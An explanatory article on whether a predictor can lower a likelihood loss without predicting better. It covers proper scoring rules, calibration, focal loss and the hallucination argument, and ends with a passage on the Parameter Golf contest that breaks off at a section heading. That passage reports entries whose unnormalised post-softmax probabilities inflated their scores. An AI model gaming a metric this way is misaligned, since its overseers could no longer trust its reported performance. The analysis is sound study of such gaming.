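# Can a model game a likelihood loss through the probabilities it reports?

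## What a likelihood loss rewards, and what would count as gaming it

A likelihood loss scores a probabilistic prediction by the probability it gave to what then happened, and the higher that probability, the lower the loss. Language models are trained on one such loss, cross-entropy, computed on each next word or word fragment. Weather forecasters use the same formula under other names, and seismologists use a version for counts, the Poisson loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the observed number of events under a predicted rate. In each case the predictor supplies the numbers that go into the formula, which raises an old worry that it could lower its loss by choosing them cleverly, without predicting any better.

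Weather forecasters were the first to worry about gaming a score. By 1950, meteorologists had been arguing about how to grade forecasts for more than half a century. That year, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) that a forecaster who knows the grading scheme may end up "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than what the weather will do. Brier thought most grading schemes would always have some influence of this kind, but he believed that a scheme for forecasts stated as probabilities could leave the forecaster nothing to gain from saying anything but what he thought.

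### Reports, likelihood and log loss

A model's report is the probability, rate or density that it outputs and that enters the loss. The likelihood is the probability (or density) that the model's reports gave to the observed data. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.8 on Monday, 0.6 on Tuesday and 0.9 on Wednesday, and it rains on all three days, the likelihood is the product, 0.432. The log loss, also called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability reported for the outcome that occurred, averaged over cases. Here it is 0.280 nats per day, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms turn products into sums, so on a fixed set of data the model with the lowest log loss also has the highest likelihood.

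The loss rises more and more steeply as the probability reported for the actual outcome falls. It is 0 for a report of 1, 0.693 for a report of 0.5, 4.605 for a report of 0.01, and infinite for a report of 0.

Log loss is an example of a scoring rule, a function that turns a report and an outcome into a score. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, published as *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), he described a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its link to information theory. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, technical report 2005, journal version 2007) is the modern survey of the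 subject. It defines scores as rewards to maximise, and reversing their sign gives losses to minimise.

Scoring rules began as a way to pay human experts, but they also apply directly to fitting a model. Gneiting and Raftery point out that one can estimate a model's parameters by choosing those with the best average score on the data. Under a strictly proper rule, the estimate tends to the true parameters as the data grow, provided the model can represent the truth. Maximum likelihood is this procedure with the log score. A model in training has no beliefs to report honestly or dishonestly in the way an expert does. The optimiser moves the model's reports towards the lowest average loss, so what the model learns to report depends on where that minimum is.

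### Why the true probabilities give the lowest log loss

Let outcome i have true probability pᵢ, and let the model report qᵢ for it. Average the loss over the outcomes, weighted by how often they really occur, and the expected log loss splits in two:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the truth, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from truth to report, the extra loss from reporting q when the truth is p. Only the second depends on the report, so a model can game the loss only if this term can go below zero.

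It can't, and the reason takes one line. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = qᵢ/pᵢ, multiply by pᵢ and add up:

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ = 1 − 1 = 0

Reversing the sign shows that the divergence is at least zero, and that it equals zero only if every qᵢ equals pᵢ. The log loss is therefore strictly proper, which *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) derives from the same inequality. The last step uses the fact that the reports add up to 1, which is the only thing in the argument that limits how large they can be.

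The general case can be shown on a graph of expected loss against p, the true chance of an event that either happens or doesn't. Each fixed report gives a straight line, because its expected loss is an average of two fixed losses weighted by p and 1 − p. For log loss, the lower edge of the lines for all possible reports is the entropy, a smooth arch that rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.693 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at p = 1. The line for the report 0.7 touches the arch at p = 0.7 and lies above it everywhere else. Leonard Savage characterised proper rules this way in his 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery give the rigorous version, in which every strictly proper rule, under mild conditions, comes from a strictly curved arch and the lines that touch it. Each such arch gives a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many.

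The log loss is local, which means that it depends only on the probability reported for the outcome that occurred, and not on how the model spread the rest. With three or more possible outcomes, the logarithm is the only proper local rule, up to rescaling. This result is half a century old, and *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) showed that it holds even without the original assumption that the rule is differentiable. (With two outcomes, every rule is local, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.) Locality is convenient when scoring a prediction over many thousands of possible outcomes. But it also means that the log loss doesn't check the probabilities reported for outcomes that did not occur, so whoever uses it has to make sure by other means that the probabilities sum to one.

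### A rule that pays for exaggeration

The most natural way to reward a forecaster would be to pay out the probability she gave to what happened: 70 cents if she said 70% and it rained. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score, and *How to show a probabilistic model is better* (2015) refers to it as the naive scoring rule. It isn't proper. Let the true chance of rain be 0.7 and let her report q. She can expect

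0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which goes up with q all the way to the end of the scale. If she says 0.7 she can expect 58 cents; if she claims certainty, 70. The best report is 1, and it would be 1 for any true chance above one half. In the picture of lines and arches, the lower edge is now a tent with straight sides. The lines for all reports cross at its peak, where the true chance is one half, and everywhere else only an extreme report, 0 or 1, touches it.

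The table compares the expected loss under this rule with that under two proper ones when the true chance is 0.7. The linear loss is 1 minus the probability given to the outcome that occurs. The Brier score, which Brier proposed in the 1950 paper, is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1.

| Report | Linear loss | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
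| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under both proper rules, expected loss is lowest when the report is 0.7, the true probability. Under the Brier score, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, because the excess over the minimum depends only on the squared distance from the true probability. The worst possible Brier score on a single event is 1. The log loss penalizes overconfidence more heavily and has no upper limit.

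Brier gave an example of ten forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. He added up the squared errors for both classes, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those of the definition above. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42, while saying 20% every time scores 0.44. Always forecasting "no rain", the most frequent outcome, would look good on a simple count of hits but scores 0.60. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat the system with zeros and ones that his skill does not justify.

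That count of hits, called accuracy in machine learning, rewards the forecaster whenever the outcome she reported as most likely occurs. Gneiting and Raftery classify it as proper but not strictly proper. If the true chance is 0.7, an honest report maximizes her expected score, but so does a report of 0.51 or 0.99. A report of 0.3 does worse because it earns the reward only 30% of the time. Misreporting never raises her expected score, but it doesn't lower it either if the same outcome remains the most likely, so we can learn little about the probabilities from a good score.

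The linear rule also rewards exaggeration for continuous quantities. Suppose a forecaster's true belief about tomorrow's temperature, suitably scaled, is the standard normal distribution, and her score is the density she reported at the value that occurs. If she reports her true belief, she scores 0.282 on average. If she reports a uniform density over only the values within half a unit of the centre, she scores 0.383 on average, even though she believes the temperature will probably fall outside that range.

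Bessler (1989) reports a laboratory test in which subjects forecast under an improper rule. The experimenters had screened the subjects to keep only those who valued money in proportion to its amount. Over many periods, the subjects exploited the rule as the theory predicts, though inexperienced subjects could miss the best strategy in the early rounds. We should expect roughly the same of an optimiser, which doesn't need to understand the rule if it gets enough rounds of feedback.

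Under any proper scoring rule, an honest report does best on average, but a dishonest one can still score better on a single event. If the true chance is 0.7, a report of 0.9 beats a report of 0.7 in seven cases out of ten, with a log loss of 0.105 against 0.357. In the other three it does much worse, 2.303 against 1.204, so its average loss is higher over a long run.

### Calibration and sharpness

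So far the true chance has been fixed. In practice a model predicts many cases with different chances, and its reports can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that reports match frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance occur. Sharpness is how far calibrated reports separate the likely cases from the unlikely ones. Following earlier work with colleagues, Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as making the sharpest predictions possible subject to calibration.

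The expected loss splits along the same line. Sort the cases into groups that received the same report q, and let c be the frequency with which the event really occurs in a group. Within each group the earlier identity applies, with c as the truth: the loss is the entropy of c plus the divergence from c to q. Average over the groups. The entropy part can in turn be written as the entropy of the overall base rate, less whatever the grouping has gained by pulling the frequencies apart. So

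expected log loss = entropy of the base rate − gain from separating cases + cost of miscalibration

where the gain is the average divergence from the base rate to c (measured with c as the truth) and the cost is the average divergence from c to q.

Suppose half of a set of events each have a 0.8 chance of occurring and the other half each have a 0.2 chance, so that half occur overall. Three forecasters report a probability for each event.

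| Reports | Base-rate entropy | Gain from separating | Cost of miscalibration | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.640 |

The forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events occur, but the forecasts give no information about which ones will. Moving to 0.8 and 0.2 cuts the loss by more than a quarter without improving calibration, which was already perfect. This is not gaming, because the new reports carry information about which events will occur, and the loss falls by exactly the amount of that information.

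The forecaster who says 0.95 and 0.05 tells the cases apart equally well but overstates the difference. She still beats the calibrated forecaster who always says 0.5, and would do so until her reports reached about 0.964 and 0.036. So a lower log loss doesn't guarantee better calibration, and someone who cares about calibration has to measure it separately. She could also reduce her loss to 0.500 by saying 0.8 instead of 0.95, and 0.2 instead of 0.05. That wouldn't be gaming either, because her reports would then match the frequencies, even though she would have learnt nothing new about any single event.

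Brier examined a series of 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but when the forecasters said 80% or more, it rained only half of the time. They could rank occasions by how likely rain was, but they needed to adjust their probabilities. Brier also noted that comparing forecast probabilities with observed frequencies isn't enough to judge how useful forecasts are, because one also has to know how often the forecasters used the extreme categories.

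The "true chance" of rain is relative to what the forecaster can know. Suppose a second forecaster has a radar image that splits the 0.8 days into two kinds: on two thirds of them the chance of rain is 0.95, and on the remaining third it is 0.5. Her calibrated reports have an average loss of 0.363 on those days, where the first forecaster could do no better than 0.500. A report of 0.95 can therefore be honest from her but an exaggeration from the first forecaster, and one can't tell which it is from the report alone.

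Because of the entropy term, the lowest achievable expected loss depends on the events scored, and it can differ greatly between sets of events. In a desert where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster who always says 20% has an expected log loss of 0.292. Where the chance of rain is 50% every day, even a perfect forecaster cannot get an expected loss below 0.693. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only for exactly the same set of situations. A forecaster who can choose which situations she is scored on could improve her average by choosing more predictable ones.

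Gaming a likelihood loss means lowering the measured loss through reports that do not describe the outcomes better, or by changing what is scored so that it is easier to predict. Better calibration and finer separation of the cases are not gaming. The move to the desert is gaming if the score is meant to measure skill. The definition does not require intent, because an optimiser can produce the same numbers as a deliberate cheat without intending to.

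### What the proof takes for granted

Strict propriety guarantees that no report scores better than the true probabilities, but the guarantee depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

The reports must be normalised, meaning that they sum (or, for densities, integrate) to 1 over all possible outcomes. This is the first equation in Brier's paper. The log loss needs this constraint because without it a model could report 1 for rain and also 1 for no rain, and have a loss of zero whatever the weather. The log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability reported for the outcome that occurred, so the score would not reveal the problem. Brier's score would penalise these reports because it sums squared errors over both classes, and the 1 reported for the outcome that did not occur adds a squared error of 1.

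The proof holds p fixed while q varies, so it applies only if the report affects neither the outcome nor the question. If a report can change the chance of the event or which events get scored, the entropy is no longer constant, and a model can lower its loss by making the scored outcomes more predictable instead of by describing them accurately.

Treating a low loss as evidence of predictive skill also assumes that the reporter doesn't know the outcome. Without that assumption, the loss still rewards an honest report, because someone who has seen the answer does best by giving it a probability of 1, which is correct given what she knows. But a loss near zero, which normally suggests great skill at prediction, then shows only that she had access to the answer.

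Finally, the reporter must care about the expected score itself, but many people who receive a score care about something else that depends on it. Suppose a forecaster is paid 1 minus her Brier score and values money by its square root, as a cautious person might. If the true chance is 0.7, her best report is about 0.65, because moving towards one half makes her two possible payments more equal. This is why Bessler's screening of subjects mattered. Even a well-meant adjustment to the score can have a similar effect. Meteorologists often convert scores into skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent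 forecasts grows.

The first case below is ordinary language-model pretraining, where all four assumptions hold to a good approximation. The later cases strain them one at a time.

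## Language-model pretraining: why reshaping the probabilities does not pay

In pretraining, a network reads a large body of text and, at each position, reports a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Its last step, the softmax, turns the network's raw outputs, called logits, into positive numbers that sum to 1. The loss is the log loss on the token that actually follows. The text already exists, so no report can change what comes next, and the network makes each report before it receives the token. The optimiser works only to reduce the average loss. The only remaining way to game the loss would be to try to lower it by reshaping the probabilities, for instance by making them all more confident or all more cautious, without learning anything new about the text.

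### When a remap lowers the loss

Suppose that at many positions a model gives its top-ranked token a probability of 0.9, but that token follows only 70% of the time. If we score only whether the top-ranked token was right, the loss is 0.765 nats per position, as in the rain example in the previous section. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the loss to 0.611.

The average loss falls by the same amount with a full vocabulary. If the model lowers the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.7 and triples the probability of every other token, the others' total rises from 0.1 to 0.3. In the 70% of cases where the top token turns up, the loss rises by ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.251 nats. In the other 30%, it falls by ln 3, or 1.099 nats, whichever token turns up. On average, the loss falls by 0.154 nats.

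Reshaping the probabilities lowered the loss here only because the model was overconfident. The new probabilities match the frequencies, so the change improved calibration and did not game the loss. Once the probabilities match the true frequencies, reshaping them further cannot lower the average loss.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same holds for every strictly proper loss on binary events. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remap of its reports lowers the expected loss. When cases are grouped by report, as before, propriety makes the true frequency the best single number for each group, so a remap can lower the expected loss only where the report differs from that frequency.

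A remap looks only at the report and ignores the rest of the input. It can merge two groups of cases by giving them the same number, but it can't split one, so it never adds information about which events will occur. In terms of the earlier decomposition of expected loss, the gain from separating cases cannot rise, and any saving has to come out of the cost of miscalibration. (The remapped reports may still be wrong. Changing 0.9 to 0.6 in the example also lowers the loss, because 0.6 is a less bad description of a 70% event than 0.9 is.)

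### The post-processing gap

No real network is perfectly calibrated, so we would like to know how much miscalibration can remain when remapping the probabilities reduces the loss only a little. Allowing every possible remap is too permissive for this purpose, because an abrupt remap can reduce the loss a lot even when the reports are close to calibrated. Suppose half of all events happen, and a predictor reports 0.51 for those and 0.49 for the rest. Its reports are within 0.01 of those of a perfectly calibrated predictor that always reports 0.5. Yet a remap that sends 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1 would eliminate its entire loss.

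Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual remaps. They start with the squared loss, which is the Brier score. Write f for the report and y for the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The post-processing gap is the most that a gradual remap κ can save:

pGap = E[(y − f)²] − inf E[(y − κ(f))²]

Here κ takes probabilities to probabilities, and the adjustment κ(v) − v must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that between any two reports it changes by no more than the distance between them. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error:

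smCE = sup E[(y − f) η(f)]

where η ranges over all 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. If the reports are calibrated, the errors y − f average to zero at every level of report, and no choice of η can pick up a pattern in them. If the reports are too high in one region and too low in another, an η that is negative in the first and positive in the second will pick it up. The theorem is that

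smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 smCE

Both halves come from expanding the square. If a remap adds η(f) to each report, the expected squared loss changes by −2E[(y − f)η(f)] + E[η(f)²]. The second term is never negative and the first can save at most 2 smCE, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, take any η, let β be its correlation E[(y − f)η(f)] with the errors, and shift the reports by βη(f). The loss then falls by at least β², and a good choice of η brings β as close to smCE as we like. (Clipping the shifted reports to the range from 0 to 1 can only help.)

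For the model that reports 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, the smooth calibration error is 0.2 and the gap is 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04, the square of that error. For the predictor that reports 0.49 and 0.51, the smooth calibration error is 0.0049 and the gap is 0.0097, almost twice the error. So neither constant in the theorem can be improved.

Log loss needs a different treatment because it has no upper limit. Suppose half of all events have a 10% chance and the other half a 90% chance, and a model reports nearly 0 for the first half and nearly 1 for the second. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.05. But a gradual remap of the probabilities could reduce the log loss by an amount that grows without limit as the reports approach 0 and 1, so no bound of the same kind can hold.

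The solution is to remap the logits instead. For a probability v, the logit is t = ln(v/(1 − v)), and in terms of t the log loss becomes ln(1 + eᵗ) − yt, which is a smooth curve with a second derivative of at most 1/4. Błasiok and colleagues allow adjustments to t that are 1-Lipschitz and no larger than 4 in either direction, and they measure calibration with functions of t that are 1/4-Lipschitz and lie between −1 and 1. With the gap and the error defined in this way,

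2 smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 4 smCE

and the new calibration error is never smaller than the ordinary one. In the troublesome example it tends to 0.1, and the gap now settles at 0.4 nats. The bound one would use in practice is the left-hand one. If no permitted adjustment of the logits can save more than 0.01 nats, the smooth calibration error is at most √0.005, or about 0.07. Working on logits also suits the way people build networks, since extra layers usually go in before the final conversion to probabilities.

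### Why the model need not be close to the truth

None of this requires the model to have found the true probabilities. In the previous section, the forecaster without a radar image was calibrated, although someone with the image could do much better. A language model can be in the same position for almost all the text it predicts. To be calibrated, it only has to be locally optimal, in the sense that no simple remap of its reported probabilities would lower its loss. A local optimum usually means something different, a point where the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters is zero.

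A low loss within a restricted family of models doesn't guarantee local optimality, and logistic regression can be badly miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single input x. When the outcome is 0, x is uniform between −3 and 1, and when the outcome is 1, x is uniform between −1 and 3. The true chance of outcome 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression has to fit an S-shaped curve to these three levels. The curve with the lowest log loss rises from about 0.19 to about 0.81 between −1 and 1, so the outcome is 1 in only half of the cases given 70%. A constant report of 0.5 belongs to the same family and would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is higher. They note that the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, nonetheless claims that logistic regression is well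 calibrated by default because it optimises log loss directly.

Logistic regression cannot remap its own output, but a decision tree can do so by changing the number at each leaf. A deep network can do so approximately, because a few more layers can compute any reasonably smooth function of the logit. If such a function would noticeably lower the loss, further training should find it, or an engineer would add the layers. One version of this argument is a theorem. Suppose that training minimises the squared loss plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity, and that adding a gradual remap increases complexity by at most one unit. Then at the minimum, no such remap can reduce the squared loss by more than λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

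For real networks the argument remains heuristic, as its proponents say. Nobody has proved that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds every simple improvement of this sort. The theorems also concern expected loss over the whole population, whereas a network trains on a sample. That difference is fairly small for language models, because many of them go through their training text only once, so nearly every passage is new.

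### The rescaling argument

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), gives a shorter argument that applies directly to whole texts. They had already given it in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A text counts as "likely" if the model gives it a probability above a chosen threshold. The calibration gap is δ = |m − a|, where m is the total probability that the model gives to all likely texts and a is the share of real texts that are likely.

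Now multiply the probability of every likely text by a factor s, leave the others alone, and divide everything by the new total, so that the reports again sum to 1. The expected log loss changes by

ln(1 − m + sm) − a ln s

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is m − a, so its size is δ. If δ isn't zero, some small rescaling would lower the loss. So a model that has reached a minimum and is flexible enough to imitate this rescaling must have a δ near zero. With m = 0.9 and a = 0.7, the slope is 0.2, and the best factor, about 0.26, lowers the loss by 0.154 nats. This is the same reduction as in the first example because it is the same yes-or-no problem.

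The logarithm of the new total penalizes increases in s. Without it, the change in loss would be −a ln s, and a model could lower its loss indefinitely by increasing s.

This is a much weaker property than full calibration, since it compares two numbers at one threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which knows nothing of the language can satisfy it by giving every text the same probability. At their threshold, 1 divided by the number of plausible but erroneous texts, no text from such a model counts as likely, so both shares are zero. An auditor can easily check δ, though, by drawing some real texts and some texts from the model and comparing the fractions whose probability exceeds the threshold.

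The purpose of the argument is to explain hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. Even if the training text contained no errors, the rate at which a pretrained model generates errors would be at least

2 × (error rate in telling valid texts from errors) − (valid texts ÷ erroneous texts) − δ

where the model does the telling by means of the same threshold, on an even mixture of valid texts and random errors. For birthdays the middle term is small, as there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and pretraining keeps δ small too. In a stylised model of such arbitrary facts, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. A model could avoid every error by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be a very poor predictor of text, and its log loss would show it. So cross-entropy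 does not reward evasion any more than it rewards exaggeration. Its optimum is a good description of the text, which is a different thing from a reliable source of facts.

### Calibration over the meaning of answers

The first evidence that pretrained models are calibrated came from multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single token. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 histograms, which show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Calibration is harder to judge on open questions, because pretraining scores only the tokens and a model can express the same answer in different tokens. For example, it may give the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence.

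In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration extends to the meaning of a model's answers. For each question, they drew 50 responses from a model at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unaltered, and grouped the responses by meaning. For mathematical answers they mostly compared the extracted final results, and elsewhere they used a second language model to do the grouping. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right.

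They ran more than 650 such evaluations on Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Google models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some were "base" models straight from pretraining, and others were "instruct" models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard). Each prompt contained five worked examples, written to elicit a word or phrase, a complete sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

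| Model and style of answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Base, short answer or sentence | Nearly all well calibrated, on all four sets |
| Instruct, any style | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Base, chain of thought | Underconfident on both mathematics sets |
| Instruct, chain of thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration did not depend on size or accuracy. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, even though they got many more questions wrong. This is expected if calibration depends on local optimality rather than on closeness to the truth. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions found instead that calibration improved with scale.

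Nakkiran and colleagues explain the results by extending the remapping argument. Suppose that on questions where a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is correct only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer, until those probabilities add up to 60%, would lower the loss by about 0.023 nats per answer. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment lowers its expected log loss. But the network produces its answer one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token, by an amount that depends on how likely each meaning is to emerge at the end. This is easy for "What is the capital of France?", but for a problem that takes ten lines of algebra, the network would need to predict its conclusion before writing the first line.

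That would explain why calibration fails with chain of thought, even in models trained only by cross-entropy. When a base model reasons step by step on GSM8K, its most common answer is almost always right, but many of its 50 responses give other answers, so its confidence is well below its accuracy. A lower loss is possible, but training hasn't reached it because the required adjustment is too hard to learn. The model isn't gaming the loss, since its miscalibration makes the loss higher.

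They also tested the explanation directly. On GSM8K, they trained small add-on modules for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed over meanings. Where the module predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated. This is a correlation across one family of models and one dataset. Only the equivalence between calibration and local optimality has been fully proved. The other steps (that pretraining finds all easy improvements, and that these adjustments are easy when the model can predict its own answers) rest on weaker theorems and plausibility.

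The effect of instruction training is clearest in a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained by cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a third version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation. That method trains a model to favour the response that people preferred out of a pair, and its loss is not a proper scoring rule. Three models are a small sample, but they suggest that calibration worsens because the loss changes, not because the model is trained on instructions. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can also make a model overconfident.

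A base model can be miscalibrated on questions that differ from its training text as a whole. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Pretraining does not prevent miscalibration on these questions, because a model that predicts human writing well will also predict the mistakes in it.

### Training loss and test loss

Everything so far concerns the loss on new data. But the optimiser minimises the loss on the training data, which the network can lower by assigning higher probabilities to examples it has memorised.

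Suppose a two-class network gets every training example right and 90% of new examples right. Its logits all have the same size, and the sign of each gives the predicted class. Doubling or tripling the logits changes the loss but none of the predictions.

| Size of logit | Probability reported for the predicted class | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
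| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.602 |

Training loss falls toward zero, which on its own would look like steady progress, but test loss nearly doubles and accuracy on new examples stays at 90%. Of the four assumptions in the previous section, only the assumption that the reporter doesn't know the outcome fails here.

This happened on a large scale in image recognition. In a 2005 comparison, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that small neural networks were well calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the much larger image classifiers then in use were not. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the difference to poor generalisation, because developers trained those classifiers to fit small datasets completely, so that a low training loss no longer implied a low test loss. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that later image classifiers were often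 well calibrated, so large networks are not always overconfident.

Training habits also matter. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care mainly about accuracy and often keep training while the test loss gets worse.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to deep networks, is a common fix. It divides all logits by a single number T, chosen to give the lowest log loss on data the network did not train on. In the last row of the table, the best T is about 2.7, which brings the reported probabilities back to 0.9 and lowers the test loss from 0.602 to 0.325. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. T must be chosen on separate data because the best T for the memorised examples would be as close to zero as possible, which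 would make the overconfidence worse.

Temperature scaling is itself a remap, and its success is a sign that the network wasn't locally optimal on new data. But it has only one adjustable number, so it can't correct every kind of miscalibration. It would do nothing in the logistic-regression example, because the fitted slope was already the best one.

### Focal loss

A loss can look very much like cross-entropy and still reward misreporting. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced for object detection in 2017, multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the report for the actual outcome improves. If the model gave that outcome a probability q, it pays

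−(1 − q)^γ ln q

where γ is a constant, often 2. The intention is to spend less of the training on easy examples. With γ = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary log loss, but with γ = 2 it isn't proper. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, the expected losses are as follows.

| Report | Log loss | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.173 |
| 0.58 | 0.642 | 0.155 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.199 |
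| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.560 |

The best report is about 0.58, and even a report of 0.5 gets a lower loss than the true probability of 0.7. For an event with a true chance of 0.9, the best report is about 0.69. Moving from 0.7 to 0.58 lowers the measured loss but makes the report less accurate, so it is gaming in the sense used here, even though the optimiser is only minimising the loss. Counting correct labels wouldn't reveal it, because with two classes the best report is always on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability.

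Mukhoti and colleagues nevertheless proposed focal loss in 2020 to calibrate deep networks. A network that has memorised its training data tends to report probabilities that are too extreme, and focal loss pulls them back towards the middle, so the two errors may partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on the network, the data and γ, so the result needs checking on held-out data. With two classes, each reported probability is optimal for exactly one true probability, so if a network had minimised the expected focal loss perfectly, one could undo the distortion and convert its 0.58 back to 0.7.

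## OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest: probabilities that did not sum to one

In ordinary pretraining, the softmax makes a model's probabilities sum to 1, so the model can raise one only by lowering others. In the spring of 2026, entrants in a public OpenAI contest added extra steps after the softmax, and some of those steps allowed one probability to rise without the others falling. Claimed losses fell to about a tenth of the best valid score, although the underlying predictions were often worse than those of the plain network.

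Parameter Golf entrants had to train the best language model they could in at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the code and weights together had to fit in 16 MB. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants. Each entry was a numbered pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code repository, and had a public discussion. OpenAI required entrants to include the weights, the supporting code, a training log and a script to run them, so other participants could rerun an entry and argue about it. Most of the evidence on the invalid scores comes from those arguments.

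### Bits per byte

The score was the log loss on held-out web text in a different unit. Take logarithms to base 2, add up the loss over all the tokens, and divide by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂(probability reported for the token that occurred) ÷ number of bytes

A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible bytes scores 8, as the participant leon2k2k2k notes in *Parameter Golf*. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2244, and the best valid entry lowered this to 1.0565.

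Dividing the loss by the number of bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), a study of the contest's submissions, reports that tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 cover about 2.4 bytes each, and tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 about 3.7. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a loss per token would favour the small vocabulary. The baseline's loss of 1.2244 bits per byte is about 2.9 bits per token, the same as if it gave every correct token a probability of 13%.

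The comparison is fair only if the tokens preserve the text. One entry first converted all the text to lower case, so its model never had to predict a capital letter. A ruling disallowed it. A later entry replaced capitals with marker tokens, which the model also had to predict. This was valid because the original text could be recovered exactly.

Bits per byte also measures compression. Arithmetic coding can use a model's probabilities to compress a text into a file whose length is almost exactly the model's total loss in bits. The baseline could therefore compress web text to about 15% of its original size. One entry claimed a score of 0.1156 bits per byte, which would mean compressing it to 1.4%.

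Because the log loss is local, the scoring code read only the probability of the token that occurred. This is safe with a plain softmax, whose probabilities always sum to one. Entrants who blended the network's predictions with those from another source often computed the blended probability for the correct token alone. This saved computing the other 1,023 values, but it also meant that the score did not depend on them.

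### How a hashed cache inflates the report

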